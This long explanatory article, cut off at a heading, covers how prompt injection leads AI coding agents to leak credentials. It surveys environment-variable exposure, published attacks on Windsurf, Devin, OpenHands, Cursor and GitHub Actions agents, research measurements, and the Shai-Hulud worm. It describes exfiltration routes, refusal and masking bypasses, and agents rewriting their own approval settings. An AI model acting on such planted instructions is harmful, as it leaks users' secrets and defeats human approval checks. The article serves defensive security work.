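# Prompt injection and the secrets in AI agent environments: how credentials leak, and how to read them only at the moment of use

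## What secrets an AI agent can reach, and how prompt injection turns it against them

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker puts instructions into text that the model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from someone entitled to give them. In a plain chatbot, the harm is mostly limited to a bad answer. An AI agent can do more harm because it is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a file reader or a web client. The machine where those tools run usually also holds secrets, or credentials, which are values such as API keys, access tokens and passwords that give access to a service. Planted text can lead an agent to read these secrets and send them to the attacker. Security engineers call that last step exfiltration, which means getting data out of a system to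 someone who should not have it.

Two old habits of software engineering make the attack worthwhile. First, most of the secrets involved are bearer tokens, credentials that work for whoever presents them, so a copy works from any computer. Second, developers tend to keep these secrets in ambient state, meaning everything a running program can read or use without being given it for the task, such as environment variables, key files, logged-in sessions and cloud metadata addresses. A program that needs one key for one job can often reach all the others.

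### Agents, tools and the harness

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as hybrids of ordinary software and AI models, with four parts: one or more models, a memory of earlier steps, a set of tools, and the environment the tools act on. Some tools only collect information (search, read a file), and others change something (write a file, send an email, run a command). To update a file, an agent plans the steps, calls the reading tool, composes the new text and calls the writing tool.

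The model only produces text. When it requests a tool call, such as running a command, the ordinary software around it, called the harness, checks the request against its permission rules. If they allow it, the harness runs the call and adds the result to the model's context, which is the text the model works from at each step.

For coding agents, *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) sorts the effects of tools into reading files, writing files and executing shell commands. Execution is by far the broadest, because an unrestricted command can reach the network, read secrets, rewrite a project's history or install packages with the user's own privileges. Blocking an agent's file-reading tool from a file that contains a key therefore does little to protect the key if the shell is left open, since a shell command can still read the file.

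Such agents work on developers' own computers and, increasingly, on runners, the machines that execute automated build or review jobs. A runner does one job and often disappears afterwards, but it can still hold secrets while it runs. Microsoft's threat researchers, writing in 2026 about GitHub's build service, say a runner may receive environment variables, a token for the repository, cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages, and API keys for outside services.

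### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack in which a program joins its own database commands and a stranger's text into one string, and the database executes both. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", describes the same fault in language models in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). The user's request, the harness's standing instructions, a web page and the contents of a file all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the model cannot reliably tell which parts carry authority. Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model out of its own safety rules. A developer who confuses the two may conclude that prompt injection is a problem only for the model vendor.

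In direct prompt injection, the attacker controls part of the agent's user input. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content the agent will later read, such as a web page or a document, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Indirect injection is the greater danger to secrets because the attacker needs no account and no contact with the agent, only the ability to write somewhere the agent will read.

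A coding agent looks in many places. *Authority Is Not a String* lists five within an ordinary project folder:

- the README file, which any contributor can change;
- the instruction file for agents, which the harness loads automatically;
- skill files, which are packaged instructions for particular jobs;
- comments inside source code;
- the output of commands, including test programs and scripts fetched from the network.

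Kim and colleagues add the names and descriptions of the tools themselves, where the tools come from outside providers.

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a scenario in which a developer has an agent analyse a code repository and write documentation for it. The agent needs a shell for the job, and it runs in a container (a walled-off software environment) with network access and API keys in its environment variables. The attacker only has to place instructions in the repository's documentation. The agent treats them as part of its task and runs the commands they call for. Those commands inherit the keys, and an outgoing request sends the keys to the attacker's server. The shell, container and network all work as designed, so there is no bug to patch.

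Models do not obey planted instructions every time, but Willison warns that an attacker can rephrase and try again, so a filter sold as stopping 95% of attacks would fail by the standards of web security. By June 2025, Willison had listed more than a dozen production systems in which researchers had demonstrated the problem. In September 2026, *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) still found no published defence that fully prevents it. A careful designer therefore assumes that some planted instruction will eventually succeed, and asks what it could then reach.

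### How environment variables work, and who can read them

An environment variable is a named text value that a program receives when it starts. According to the Linux man-pages' *environ(7)*, each is a string of the form "name=value", and a child process (a program that another program launches) inherits a copy of all its parent's variables. Suppose a developer sets a cloud key as an environment variable and then opens a coding agent. By default, the harness receives the key, and so do the shell it opens, the test program the shell runs, and any script that a downloaded package runs during the test. Most of these programs have no use for the key.

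The common Unix shells let a user define an environment variable for a single command, so that only that command and its children get it. Few programs limit the variables they pass to their children unless a user makes them. In *Environment-variable security?*, a message to the mailing list of systemd, which starts and supervises services on many Linux systems, Poettering (2018) wrote, "Almost nothing in this world sanitizes env vars." The message names su and sudo, the commands for acting as another user, as the exceptions.

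An agent can also reach secrets it did not inherit, through the files in which Linux displays information about running programs. Each process has such a file for its environment, and according to the Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_environ(5)* (2026), it contains the environment as it was when the program started. The file does not reflect later changes, so if a program reads its key and then deletes the variable, the original stays in the file. MITRE's *CWE-526*, the entry on secrets stored in environment variables in a widely used catalogue of software flaws, recommends removing an unnecessary variable or clearing it to an empty value. On Linux, this keeps the secret out of the file only if it is done before the program starts.

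The Linux man-pages' *ptrace(2)* set out who may open another program's environment file. In outline:

1. A process can always read its own.
2. For any other process, the reader's user and group IDs must match those of the target, or the reader must hold a special tracing privilege.
3. The target must not have switched off an attribute that permits this kind of inspection, unless the reader holds the privilege.
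4. Any security modules on the system must agree.

On an ordinary developer's machine, the agent, its shell, the editor and the terminal all run as the same user, so each can usually read the environment variables the others started with. Yama, a security module that many administrators rely on to protect processes from each other, does not prevent this. By default, it stops a program from attaching to processes other than its own descendants, but the kernel treats reading an environment file as a lesser operation, which Yama does not restrict.

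An agent's harness can start each shell command with a cleaned set of environment variables and still leak the key, because the command may be able to read it from the harness's own environment file. Cleaning the command's variables works only if some barrier also hides the harness process from the command.

Environment variables also leak without an attacker. MITRE's examples include a website system that displayed them in debug mode, a plug-in that wrote them into build files, and a build tool that logged the ones containing passwords. The crash handler in systemd saves the crashed program's environment with its log entry. By default it deletes the accompanying memory image after a few days, but the log entry is on a separate schedule and can outlast it. Poettering warned in another message that systemd's debug logging prints the variables it passes to services. CyberArk, which sells secret-management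 software, quotes similar advice from two industry bodies, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation and the web-security group OWASP. OWASP advises avoiding environment variables for secrets unless other methods are impossible. An agent that reads logs as part of its work, for instance to find out why a build failed, can find a key it was not meant to have.

Marek Howard, to whom Poettering was replying, objected that a user's other programs can read that user's private files as easily as a process's environment, which would make a variable no worse than a file. Poettering answered that child processes inherit variables by default, but not files. Both points hold. Moving a key from a variable into a protected file keeps it out of crash reports and away from programs that don't look for it, and MITRE also rates a protected file as the better choice. It does much less against an agent under an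 attacker's direction, because the attacker will use the agent's shell, which runs as the same user, to search for the key.

### Why secrets went into the environment

The practice goes back to the Twelve-Factor App, a set of guidelines for web applications. Wiggins (2011) drafted its configuration page, *III. Config*, in June 2011. At the time, many developers wrote passwords and service addresses directly into their source code, so anyone with the code had the passwords. The published version of *III. Config* calls for strict separation of code from everything that varies between installations, including credentials. Its test is whether the team could release the code publicly at any moment without compromising a credential.

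Separate configuration files would pass that test, and the guidelines call them a huge improvement, but developers commit them to the shared repository by accident, and the files end up scattered across different places and formats. Environment variables seldom end up in a repository and work the same way in every programming language and operating system. An operator can also change one without touching the code.

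That convention was meant to keep keys from leaking with the source code, and it still does that well. A web application in 2011 mostly ran code that its developers had chosen, so it mattered little that every part of the running program could see every key. An agent, however, composes commands in response to text that strangers may have written. If that text contains an injection, the agent can act on it from inside the running process, where the convention doesn't protect the keys.

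### The rest of the ambient state

Environment variables are only one of the places where an agent can find a secret without anyone handing it over.

| Where the secret sits | What it usually is | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| .env file in a project folder | The values a developer's tools load as environment variables | Any program of the same user, and everyone with the repository if someone commits the file |
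| Cloud and SSH key files in the home directory | Keys to cloud accounts and to other machines | Any program of the same user |
| Command-line logins | The saved session of a code host's or cloud provider's command-line program | Any program of the same user, which can often just run the logged-in program without ever seeing the token |
| Tool configuration files | Keys for the services the agent's tools connect to | Any program of the same user, and everyone who gets a copy of the file |
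| Cloud metadata address | An internal network address that hands out credentials for the machine's own cloud identity | Any program on the machine that can send a request to that address |
| The model's own context | Whatever a user pasted or a tool returned | The model, and anyone who can see its output, its history or its logs |

*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) calls the .env file a convenience and not a security boundary, though many developers treat it as the safe place for secrets. If the agent is allowed to read the file, its contents enter the model's context as tool output. From there, a secret can turn up in a reply, generated code or a saved transcript, even long after the developer has fixed the file's permissions.

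Security researchers have an older term, ambient authority, for the general arrangement in which a program holds every privilege of its environment, with no separate grant for each credential. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) applies the term to agent skills, the packages of written instructions and scripts that users install to teach an agent a new job. Many skills run directly on the user's machine, so they can access its environment variables, .env and cloud credential files, and network. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal campaign that ran through July 2026 and reached more than 1.7 million installations. It collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and package-manager tokens from developers' workstations and from runners, nearly matching the list in the table above.

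Tool configuration files are the newest place where agents can find secrets. Many agents connect to outside services through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the small programs that make the connection, called MCP servers, usually need a key. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% required credentials. About 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for delegated access that avoids handing out a permanent key. It also cites a survey of public code on GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files. Only 2,117 of them, about 9%, were valid, so a count of leaked strings overstates the number of usable credentials. But no survey covers the same files on private machines, where the keys presumably do work, since someone is using them.

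### The three conditions for theft

Willison lists three requirements for stealing a secret that an agent can reach: the agent has access to private data, it takes in untrusted content, and it can communicate with the outside. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

Teaching slides from UT Austin apply this to coding agents. The private data are SSH keys, API tokens, .env files and unreleased source code. Untrusted content arrives in README files, bug reports, web pages, proposed code changes and third-party packages. Ways to send data out include making network requests, pushing code, commenting on a proposed change and publishing a package. The last three are easy to overlook. A team that blocks all traffic except to its code host may feel safe, but an agent can still leak a key by posting it in a comment on a public page of that host. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*,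 gives further examples from a month of published attacks, including images that load from an attacker's address and domain name lookups that carry data inside the name.

Theft needs all three conditions, so removing any one prevents it. The agent's job often determines which one to remove. For example, an agent that reviews code from strangers has to read untrusted content, so the slides suggest running it with no readable secrets or with the network off.

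In October 2025 Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a design rule, which Meta credits to Willison's trifecta and to a similarly named policy for the Chromium browser. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A**: it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B**: it can access sensitive systems or private data;
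- **C**: it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta gives the example of an imaginary email assistant. A spam message contains instructions to collect the private contents of the inbox and mail them to the attacker, and an assistant with all three properties can comply. The designer can block the attack by removing any one of them. Without A, the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, so it never sees the instructions. Without B, it works in a test environment that holds no private data. Without C, it sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft.

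Under Meta's rule, an agent whose task needs all three properties in one session should not act autonomously and needs supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. The rule covers the whole session because planted text stays in the model's context until someone starts a new one. Meta allows the agent to switch partway through, for example from browsing the web to working on internal systems with outside communication turned off, as long as no path from A through B to C stays open.

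Willison's third condition is a way to send data out. Meta's C also includes changing state, so it covers an agent that deletes a database or merges bad code without sending any data out. This makes Meta's rule stricter. A coding agent with an ordinary shell, working on code from outside contributors with the user's keys in reach, has all three properties from the start, so by Meta's standard it should not run unattended. Meta acknowledges that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail when a user clicks through a warning without reading it, and that the rule supplements least privilege (giving each program only the access its task needs) but does not replace it.

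### From introduction to replay

The three conditions describe one moment. Kenney and colleagues follow the secret over a longer stretch, in a chain of five stages.

1. **Introduction.** A reusable secret enters something the agent works with: a user's message, a prompt template, a source file, a tool definition, an MCP configuration file.
2. **Propagation.** The system copies it. Model context, conversation history, execution logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages can each end up with a copy.
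3. **Trigger.** Something calls for the secret's disclosure or misuse. It may be direct or indirect prompt injection, a malicious response from a tool, or a plain mistake by the model.
4. **Execution.** The credential authorises whatever its permissions allow: reading, writing, deleting, publishing, running up a computing bill, or moving on to other systems.
5. **Persistence.** A long-lived bearer token goes on working outside the original agent and session, and the attacker can replay it from elsewhere.

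The order of trigger and propagation can vary. A key that a user pastes into a chat spreads before the trigger, perhaps weeks before. A key in an environment variable may stay out of the model's context until an injected instruction makes the agent read it, and then trigger and propagation happen together.

The fifth stage determines how long the damage lasts. Kenney and colleagues cite earlier research on public code repositories, where many leaked secrets stayed valid long after the commit that exposed them. Fixing the flaw that leaked a key does not disable the key. Someone has to notice the leak and revoke the key, but a hijacked agent's log may show only a normal-looking command.

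A designer has most control over the first two stages. If no reusable credential enters the model's context or any state the agent can read, most of the places that would have kept a copy never receive one. Kenney and colleagues also warn that this does not solve the problem at the fourth stage, since an agent that holds no secret can still carry out a destructive operation that its connection permits.

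### Theft and misuse in place

An attacker who steals a credential can use it from another machine, at leisure, for anything the credential allows. Prompt injection also lets an attacker misuse a credential without ever seeing its value, by making the agent send the harmful request through its normal connection. The service receives a valid credential from the expected program. In security terms, the agent is a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using it on another's behalf. Misuse can still lead to exfiltration, as when an agent with access to a private repository copies private code into a public comment without exposing its token.

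The distinction matters because the main defences for secrets work against theft. A secret store is a service that holds secrets, checks who asks for them and logs each read. It lets a program fetch a key at the moment of use, when it makes the request that needs the key, instead of holding it from start-up. Workload identity federation removes the need for a stored key. The program presents an identity token, a signed statement of which program is running (usually an OpenID Connect JWT), and receives a short-lived access token in exchange. A credential broker is a separate service that attaches the real credential to an agent's request or issues the agent a short-lived one. A sender-constrained token works only with proof of a private key held by its rightful user, so a copied token is useless without that key.

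None of these measures stops misuse, because the tricked agent is the rightful user. The store accepts its request, the identity token is genuine, and the broker attaches the credential as usual. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised there. Defending against misuse requires narrower permissions, checks on each action by software outside the model, and human approval for irreversible steps.

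Kenney and colleagues work at Corvic AI, which makes the broker they assessed. They rated the risk that an agent discovers a credential in its environment at 20 out of 25 without the broker and 4 with it. For a connection with excessive permissions, the score fell only from 20 to 15, since a token with write permission keeps that permission wherever it is stored. These scores are rough judgements, not measurements, and they come from people with a product to sell, so the smaller reduction is more believable.

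## 2025: coding agents on developers' machines are made to leak keys

In August 2025 Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, published a report a day on prompt injection flaws in AI products. Willison summarised the first fifteen, which cover ten products, including ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules. Rehberger's reports on three coding agents, Windsurf, Devin and OpenHands, describe the whole theft, from the planted text to the request that carries a secret to the attacker's server. He had reported the flaws to each vendor months before publishing.

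### Windsurf, Devin and OpenHands

Windsurf is a code editor based on Microsoft's VS Code, with a built-in agent called Cascade. *Hijacking Windsurf*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes an attack that planted text at the top of a source code file. When the developer asked Cascade to analyse the file, the agent read the project's .env file and sent its contents to an outside server. It sent them through a tool for reading web pages, since the address of a requested page can carry data. Windsurf let the agent use that tool without approval. Rehberger reported the problem on 30 May 2025. The company acknowledged the report within days but answered no further questions, and Rehberger published after three months, withholding the injection text. Windsurf then said it was working on fixes but gave no date.

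Cognition's Devin runs in the cloud on its own virtual machine. Users can keep their secrets in a built-in secret manager, but Devin loads them into the machine as environment variables. In Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means*, the planted text was in a GitHub issue, an entry in a project's public list of bugs and requests. Rehberger asked Devin to investigate the newest open issue, and the agent, without needing approval, used a shell command to send its environment variables to an outside server. The first attempts failed with errors, and Devin corrected the request until one worked. In other tests, again without needing approval, Devin put the variables into the address of a page it opened in its browser, and pasted Jira and Slack tokens into an outside website.

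Devin also has a tool that gives a port on its machine a public internet address, so that users can try out websites it has built. In Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action*, Rehberger planted instructions on a web page. Devin refused them at first, so he split them across two pages. The first page had the agent start a web server that exposed the machine's files, and the second had it open the port and send out the address. Again, no person had to confirm. Cognition acknowledged Rehberger's report of 6 April 2025 but, in the four months before publication, did not answer questions about fixes. *Devin Agent Security Risks*, a later rating by the security vendor Adversa AI, still lists that secrets are kept in environment variables and that, in the cloud, individual actions don't need approval by default.

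Embrace The Red's *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta* describes an attack on OpenHands, an open-source agent from All-Hands AI. Instructions on a web page made the agent leak the GitHub access token in its environment through the address of an image, which OpenHands displayed in its chat, again without approval. The model refused to fetch the token when the instructions requested it openly, so Rehberger described it indirectly. OpenHands also blanked out the token wherever it recognised it in the output, so he had the agent encode it first. Both safeguards depended on recognising a form that the attacker could change. All-Hands AI received the report on 13 March 2025 and had released no fix when Rehberger published on 9 August. A reply arrived the same day.

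### The ways out

The slides for Rehberger's December 2025 talk, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (Embrace The Red, 2025), list five ways a secret can leak from Devin alone: through images, the shell, the web tool, an opened port, and integrations with other services. The main ones differ in which software makes the connection.

| Way out | How the secret leaves | Where a defender can close it |
|---|---|---|
| Web fetch | The agent requests a page and puts the secret in the address | The harness: approval, or a list of allowed sites |
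| Shell request | A command, or a program the agent writes, sends the secret over the network | The network settings of the machine or container |
| Rendered image | The agent's reply refers to an image, and the program that displays the reply requests it from the attacker's server | The display program: load images only from trusted sites |
| Opened port | The agent publishes a service on its machine, and the attacker connects and downloads files | The tool that publishes ports: remove it, or require approval |

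Each route has to be closed separately. A firewall around Devin's machine would stop the shell requests, but the chat window on the user's own computer would still load the image. Cognition had closed one route. Slack normally fetches linked pages to show previews, but Rehberger found this switched off for Devin's messages, so the secret leaked that way only if a user clicked the link. The other routes still worked. An attacker can also combine routes, as in the port attack, where the new public address reached Rehberger's server through an image.

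The shell is the hardest route to close because so many programs use the network. Claude Code required approval for most commands but ran a few network diagnostic commands without it. These commands look up domain names, and a lookup can send a secret to whoever runs the domain. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* describes the same leak in Amazon's coding agent. Amazon patched the leak without publishing an advisory.

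A list of allowed sites can still let data leak if an attacker can get an account or a server on one of them. Willison recounts that ChatGPT loaded images from a Microsoft storage domain where anyone can open an account and log incoming requests. The suggested list of allowed domains for OpenAI's Codex included one where anyone can rent a server.

Vendors have known for years that image requests can leak data, but the problem still occurs. Willison (2026) describes how Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email to the user's own inbox without approval. When the user opened the message, it loaded external images, and the requests for those images could carry data to an attacker.

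### How widespread the problem was

Each of Rehberger's posts demonstrates attacks on a single product. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight widely used coding agents part by part, withholding their names while the vendors dealt with the reports. They intercepted the messages between each agent and its model, and read or reverse-engineered the code where they could. They found 15 security issues. By chaining these, they made five of the agents run an attacker's commands and four send out files from anywhere on the machine, all in the default settings and without the user's approval.

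In one of the chains, the planted text was in a Git issue. The agent read a file outside the project folder, a shell configuration file of the kind where developers often set API keys. It then drew a diagram containing an image and leaked the key through the image's address. Lee and colleagues tested this on a private repository. Three of the eight agents read files outside the project without asking. The vendors fixed two of the 15 issues and gave them public vulnerability numbers. They dismissed some further reports as intended behaviour, largely because the user starts the task in which the attack happens. By that standard, hardly any indirect prompt injection would count as a flaw, since a user nearly always starts the task.

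Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, measured how often such attacks succeed. They used five popular rule files, each with a matching open-source project, and added one of 314 payloads at a time. Rule files hold standing instructions for an agent, and developers often copy them from public collections. The payloads covered 70 techniques from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacker behaviour. The researchers then asked the editor for a routine clean-up of the code. They had switched on automatic approval in both editors they tested, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, so commands ran without the user's confirmation.

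On one project tested with every combination of editor and model, the attack success rate ranged from 41.1% for Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 83.4% for Cursor choosing its own model. Claude 4 Sonnet followed the planted text 69.1% of the time in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot, so the editor affects the success rate as well as the model. Across the five projects in Cursor, payloads aimed at credentials succeeded in 68.2% of runs and those aimed at exfiltrating data in 55.6%. The exfiltration figure comes from only nine payloads, each run once per project.

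Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the editor ran the target command, even if the command achieved nothing, such as a search for keys on a machine that had none. The rates therefore measure how often editors ran the commands, not the chance of losing a key. They are for models from mid-2025; researchers tested newer ones in 2026. The rates also depend heavily on wording. In a smaller test with 20 payloads, 15 succeeded with the standard framing, but at most one did when parts of the framing were removed. The payloads were in plain, undisguised language.

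CAI, an open-source security agent, also leaked an API key. It probes other people's systems for weaknesses, so it routinely reads hostile material. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) set up a web server whose page contained instructions, and had CAI examine it. In one variant, CAI sent the server its environment variables, including the key. One of those variables indicates that CAI was running in a container, which separated it from the host computer but did not protect the key, because the key was also inside the container.

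The attacks succeeded in 128 of 140 attempts, ten for each of 14 variants, most of which were aimed at taking over the machine rather than at the variables. After the developers added guardrails, none succeeded. That result may overstate the protection because several of the guardrails look for known patterns, and the developers tested them against the attacks they had built them to stop. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning themselves call the protection fragile. An earlier safeguard in CAI, which labelled server responses as data, had backfired because, according to the paper, the model took the label as a sign that the content was trustworthy.

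### Why approval prompts helped less than expected

Six of the eight agents that Lee and colleagues studied asked for the user's approval by default before running terminal commands. These prompts were a chance to refuse strange commands, but they failed for several reasons.

Some routes had no approval prompt, including Windsurf's web tool and every rendered image. In other products, the agent could switch the prompts off. GitHub Copilot kept its approval setting in a file that the agent was free to edit, so planted text could make it change the setting and then run any command. Rehberger found a similar flaw in the agent Amp, and its maker fixed it. One agent in *Takedown* let the model decide whether a command needed approval, so planted text could tell the model that it didn't. Another allowed any command line that contained the name of an approved command, even in a comment that the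 shell would ignore.

Taking away the terminal did not solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues told the agent to write the harmful commands into the project's source code, and in 277 of 314 runs the resulting file contained harmful code from the payload. Such code runs when the developer next starts the program, with no prompt from the agent. The figure counts runs in which the agent wrote harmful code, not runs in which keys were stolen.

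In *Stealing Environment Keys from Cursor IDE with a Malicious README*, Odson and Morris (2026) planted text in the README of a public repository. The text presents the theft as the fix for an error. When a user gives Cursor a link to the repository, Cursor lists the environment variables, picks out an API key, and opens a browser tab with the key in its URL, which the attacker's server logs.

Cursor asks before running a command that is not on the user's allow list, and the user can approve it once or add it to the list. Because Cursor asks about trivial commands too, users who want to save time have a reason to add them. On Windows, Cursor often wraps a simple command, such as a directory listing, in a call to PowerShell, a general-purpose shell. If the user adds that command to the list, Cursor stores only the call to PowerShell. Anything that starts with the same call then runs without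 a prompt, and that can be nearly any command.

Odson and Morris assume that many users have done this but give no figures. They also wrote the post for 0DIN, a Mozilla team that promotes its own scanner for such attacks. But the way Cursor stored the permission doesn't depend on their assumption.

A careful user can also approve a command without being able to see what it will do. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reports a 0DIN demonstration against Claude Code from June 2026. The repository contained an ordinary-looking setup procedure. When a step failed, the agent ran the suggested fix, which fetched a hidden command from a DNS record and executed it. This gave the attacker a shell with the developer's permissions and access to any API keys, SSH keys and cloud credentials on the machine. The hidden command was not in the repository, so a user reviewing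 the files or the setup step would have found little to object to.

There is still a good case for keeping the prompts, because most of the failures above are gaps in coverage or mistakes in implementation, which vendors can repair. Lee and colleagues completed no unattended attack on three of the eight agents they tested. In one of Liu and colleagues' runs, Cursor told the user that the planted step was sensitive and asked for a review before running it, but automatic approval was on and nobody was there to review it.

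Rehberger wants agents to ask for human confirmation more often, but in the right place. *Hijacking Windsurf* recommends asking before the agent contacts an untrusted server. Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* advised Cognition to ask the user through a separate channel rather than rely on confirmations inside the chat. The agent takes part in the chat, so an attacker who controls the agent can influence what the user reads there. A separate prompt for a few serious actions, such as opening a port or changing the agent's own permissions, would also give users less reason to approve without reading.

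### The same search without prompt injection

In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the largest registry of JavaScript packages. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, reported over 500 compromised packages. An infected package searched the developer's machine for GitHub tokens and cloud keys, and uploaded what it found. It then logged in to npm as the developer and published infected versions of other packages.

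According to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, the Shai-Hulud worm searched npm's settings file, environment variables and configuration files. Attackers using prompt injection search the same places, but the worm did not need prompt injection because its code ran automatically when someone installed the package.

Later versions searched more widely. In May 2026 someone published what appears to be the worm's source code, which Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026) analysed. The code checks more than 100 file paths, copies the whole process environment, gets the saved token from GitHub's command-line program, and queries the cloud metadata address. On GitHub's build runners, it reads secrets from the memory of the process that runs the job, before GitHub's log masking can hide them. The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations.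 Here's What That Means* (2026) reported that by August the security company GitGuardian had found a variant that searched 469 locations, up from 189, including the configuration files of AI tools. That month another worm, ChainDrop, hit more than 400 npm packages with a combined two billion monthly installs (Muncaster, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, 2026). By October, Trent's *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (2026) described such worms as ordinary.

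Some of this malware uses coding agents. In August 2025 attackers published infected versions of the build tool Nx that tried to use AI command-line tools already on victims' machines to look for secrets. *Malicious Nx packages used in two waves of supply chain attack* reports that GitGuardian counted 2,349 leaked secrets from that campaign. The Shai-Hulud code plants settings files in a victim's repositories that start the worm when a developer opens the project in VS Code or begins a Claude Code session. The agent's harness launches the worm without involving the model, so the model's ability to recognise an attack doesn't help.

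A model that resisted every prompt injection would therefore not have protected any keys from Shai-Hulud. The keys were exposed because they were stored where any program run by the same user could read them. Better models and filters help only against prompt injection, but moving the keys elsewhere also helps against malware like Shai-Hulud.

Replacing the stolen keys is also necessary, and CISA advised developers to do so immediately. The 2026 code can make this dangerous, because it sometimes installs a program that checks every minute, for up to 24 hours, whether a stolen GitHub token still works. If GitHub has revoked the token, the program deletes the user's home directory. This is a good reason to take an infected machine offline before revoking anything.

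Moving the keys into a secret store is also not enough if the login for the store stays on the machine, because malware that steals the login can read the keys as an authorised user. Expel's *Stories from the SOC* describes a second wave of Shai-Hulud that used stolen credentials to read secrets from the stores of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The source code that Datadog analysed reads secrets in the same way from Amazon's store in 17 regions and from HashiCorp Vault, a widely used independent store.

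## October 2025 to August 2026: agents in build pipelines, and defences that left a copy of the secret

From late 2025, researchers also attacked agents that work on build runners. Several of these agents had defences that Rehberger's targets lacked. Some harnesses removed keys from the shell's environment, some scanned the agent's output for tokens, and some restricted its network connections. Keys still leaked, usually because a defence protected one copy of the key, or blocked one way out, but missed another.

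### How a build pipeline meets the three conditions

GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, runs workflows. A workflow is a file in the repository that lists jobs and the events that start them, such as a new issue, a comment or a pull request (a proposed code change). Many teams now put an agent in a workflow to label new issues, find duplicates, review pull requests or write fixes.

Such an agent meets all three of Willison's conditions in normal use. It reads untrusted content, because anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue on most public repositories. It can reach private data, because the runner usually holds an API key for the model and GITHUB_TOKEN, which GitHub issues to each workflow job for work on the repository. It can communicate with the outside, because it posts labels, comments or code in public. An attacker can write instructions in an issue and read the stolen key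 in the agent's reply, without running a server to receive it.

In the 2025 attacks on coding agents, a developer had to ask the agent to look at the planted text. In a pipeline, an attacker can often start the agent by opening an issue, and nobody is there to refuse a strange command. If the repository is public, the attacker can also read its workflow files beforehand to see which agent it uses and which tools and secrets the agent gets.

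The people who maintain a project may not see the attack. Nakibly and Babo (2026) write in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* that the maintainer and the maintainer's agent see two different documents. GitHub never displays HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source text, but most agents receive the raw text with the comments included.

Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Comment and Control*, collected 112,568 workflows from active GitHub repositories and found 4,174 that an outsider could hijack, for example to steal credentials. They used a program they had written, called JAW, which works in stages:

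1. It works out which events start the agent, and what the attacker's text must contain to get that far.
2. It runs the workflow and traces where that text ends up in the prompt.
3. It tests which tool calls the harness will really carry out.
4. It writes an attack, tries it, and revises it after each failure.

The tests ran on private copies of the workflows with made-up secrets, so no real key leaked. Developers build workflows from shared components called actions, and the findings in the 4,174 workflows trace to 15 actions, including the official ones for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Qwen and Cursor. Fixing one action can therefore protect many projects, if they update.

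### When GitHub withholds secrets

Outside contributors usually propose changes from a fork, a personal copy of the repository. By default, GitHub gives no secrets to workflows started by pull requests from forks. Aonan Guan, a security researcher, describes this default in a post of 15 April 2026, which ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli Github* (2026) reproduces. Guan adds that some repositories make an exception, for instance by using the pull_request_target trigger, which does provide secrets. Teams that use an AI reviewer have a good reason to make an exception, since the reviewer needs a key to call its model.

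The rule does not cover issues and comments, so a workflow that starts when a stranger opens an issue has whatever secrets the team gave it. That was reasonably safe as long as the workflow was ordinary software that did not take instructions from the issue's text.

Some teams let the agent start only when a maintainer comments, adds a label or assigns the issue. Fendley and colleagues describe two ways around this. The attacker can hide the instructions in an issue that looks innocent, so that the maintainer approves it, or post harmless text and edit it after the approval but before the agent reads it.

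A maintainer's comment could also set off an attack that involved no prompt injection. The security company Tenable (2026) found that claude-code-action, Anthropic's action for running Claude Code in workflows, fetched the contributor's version of a project and started any MCP server named in its settings. An attacker could name their own program there, and the runner would execute it with access to all the workflow's secrets. Tenable reported this in February 2026, and Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.78. GMO Flatt Security found that the same action was also missing a check, which let outsiders trigger it despite the restriction to trusted users.

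### Comment and Control

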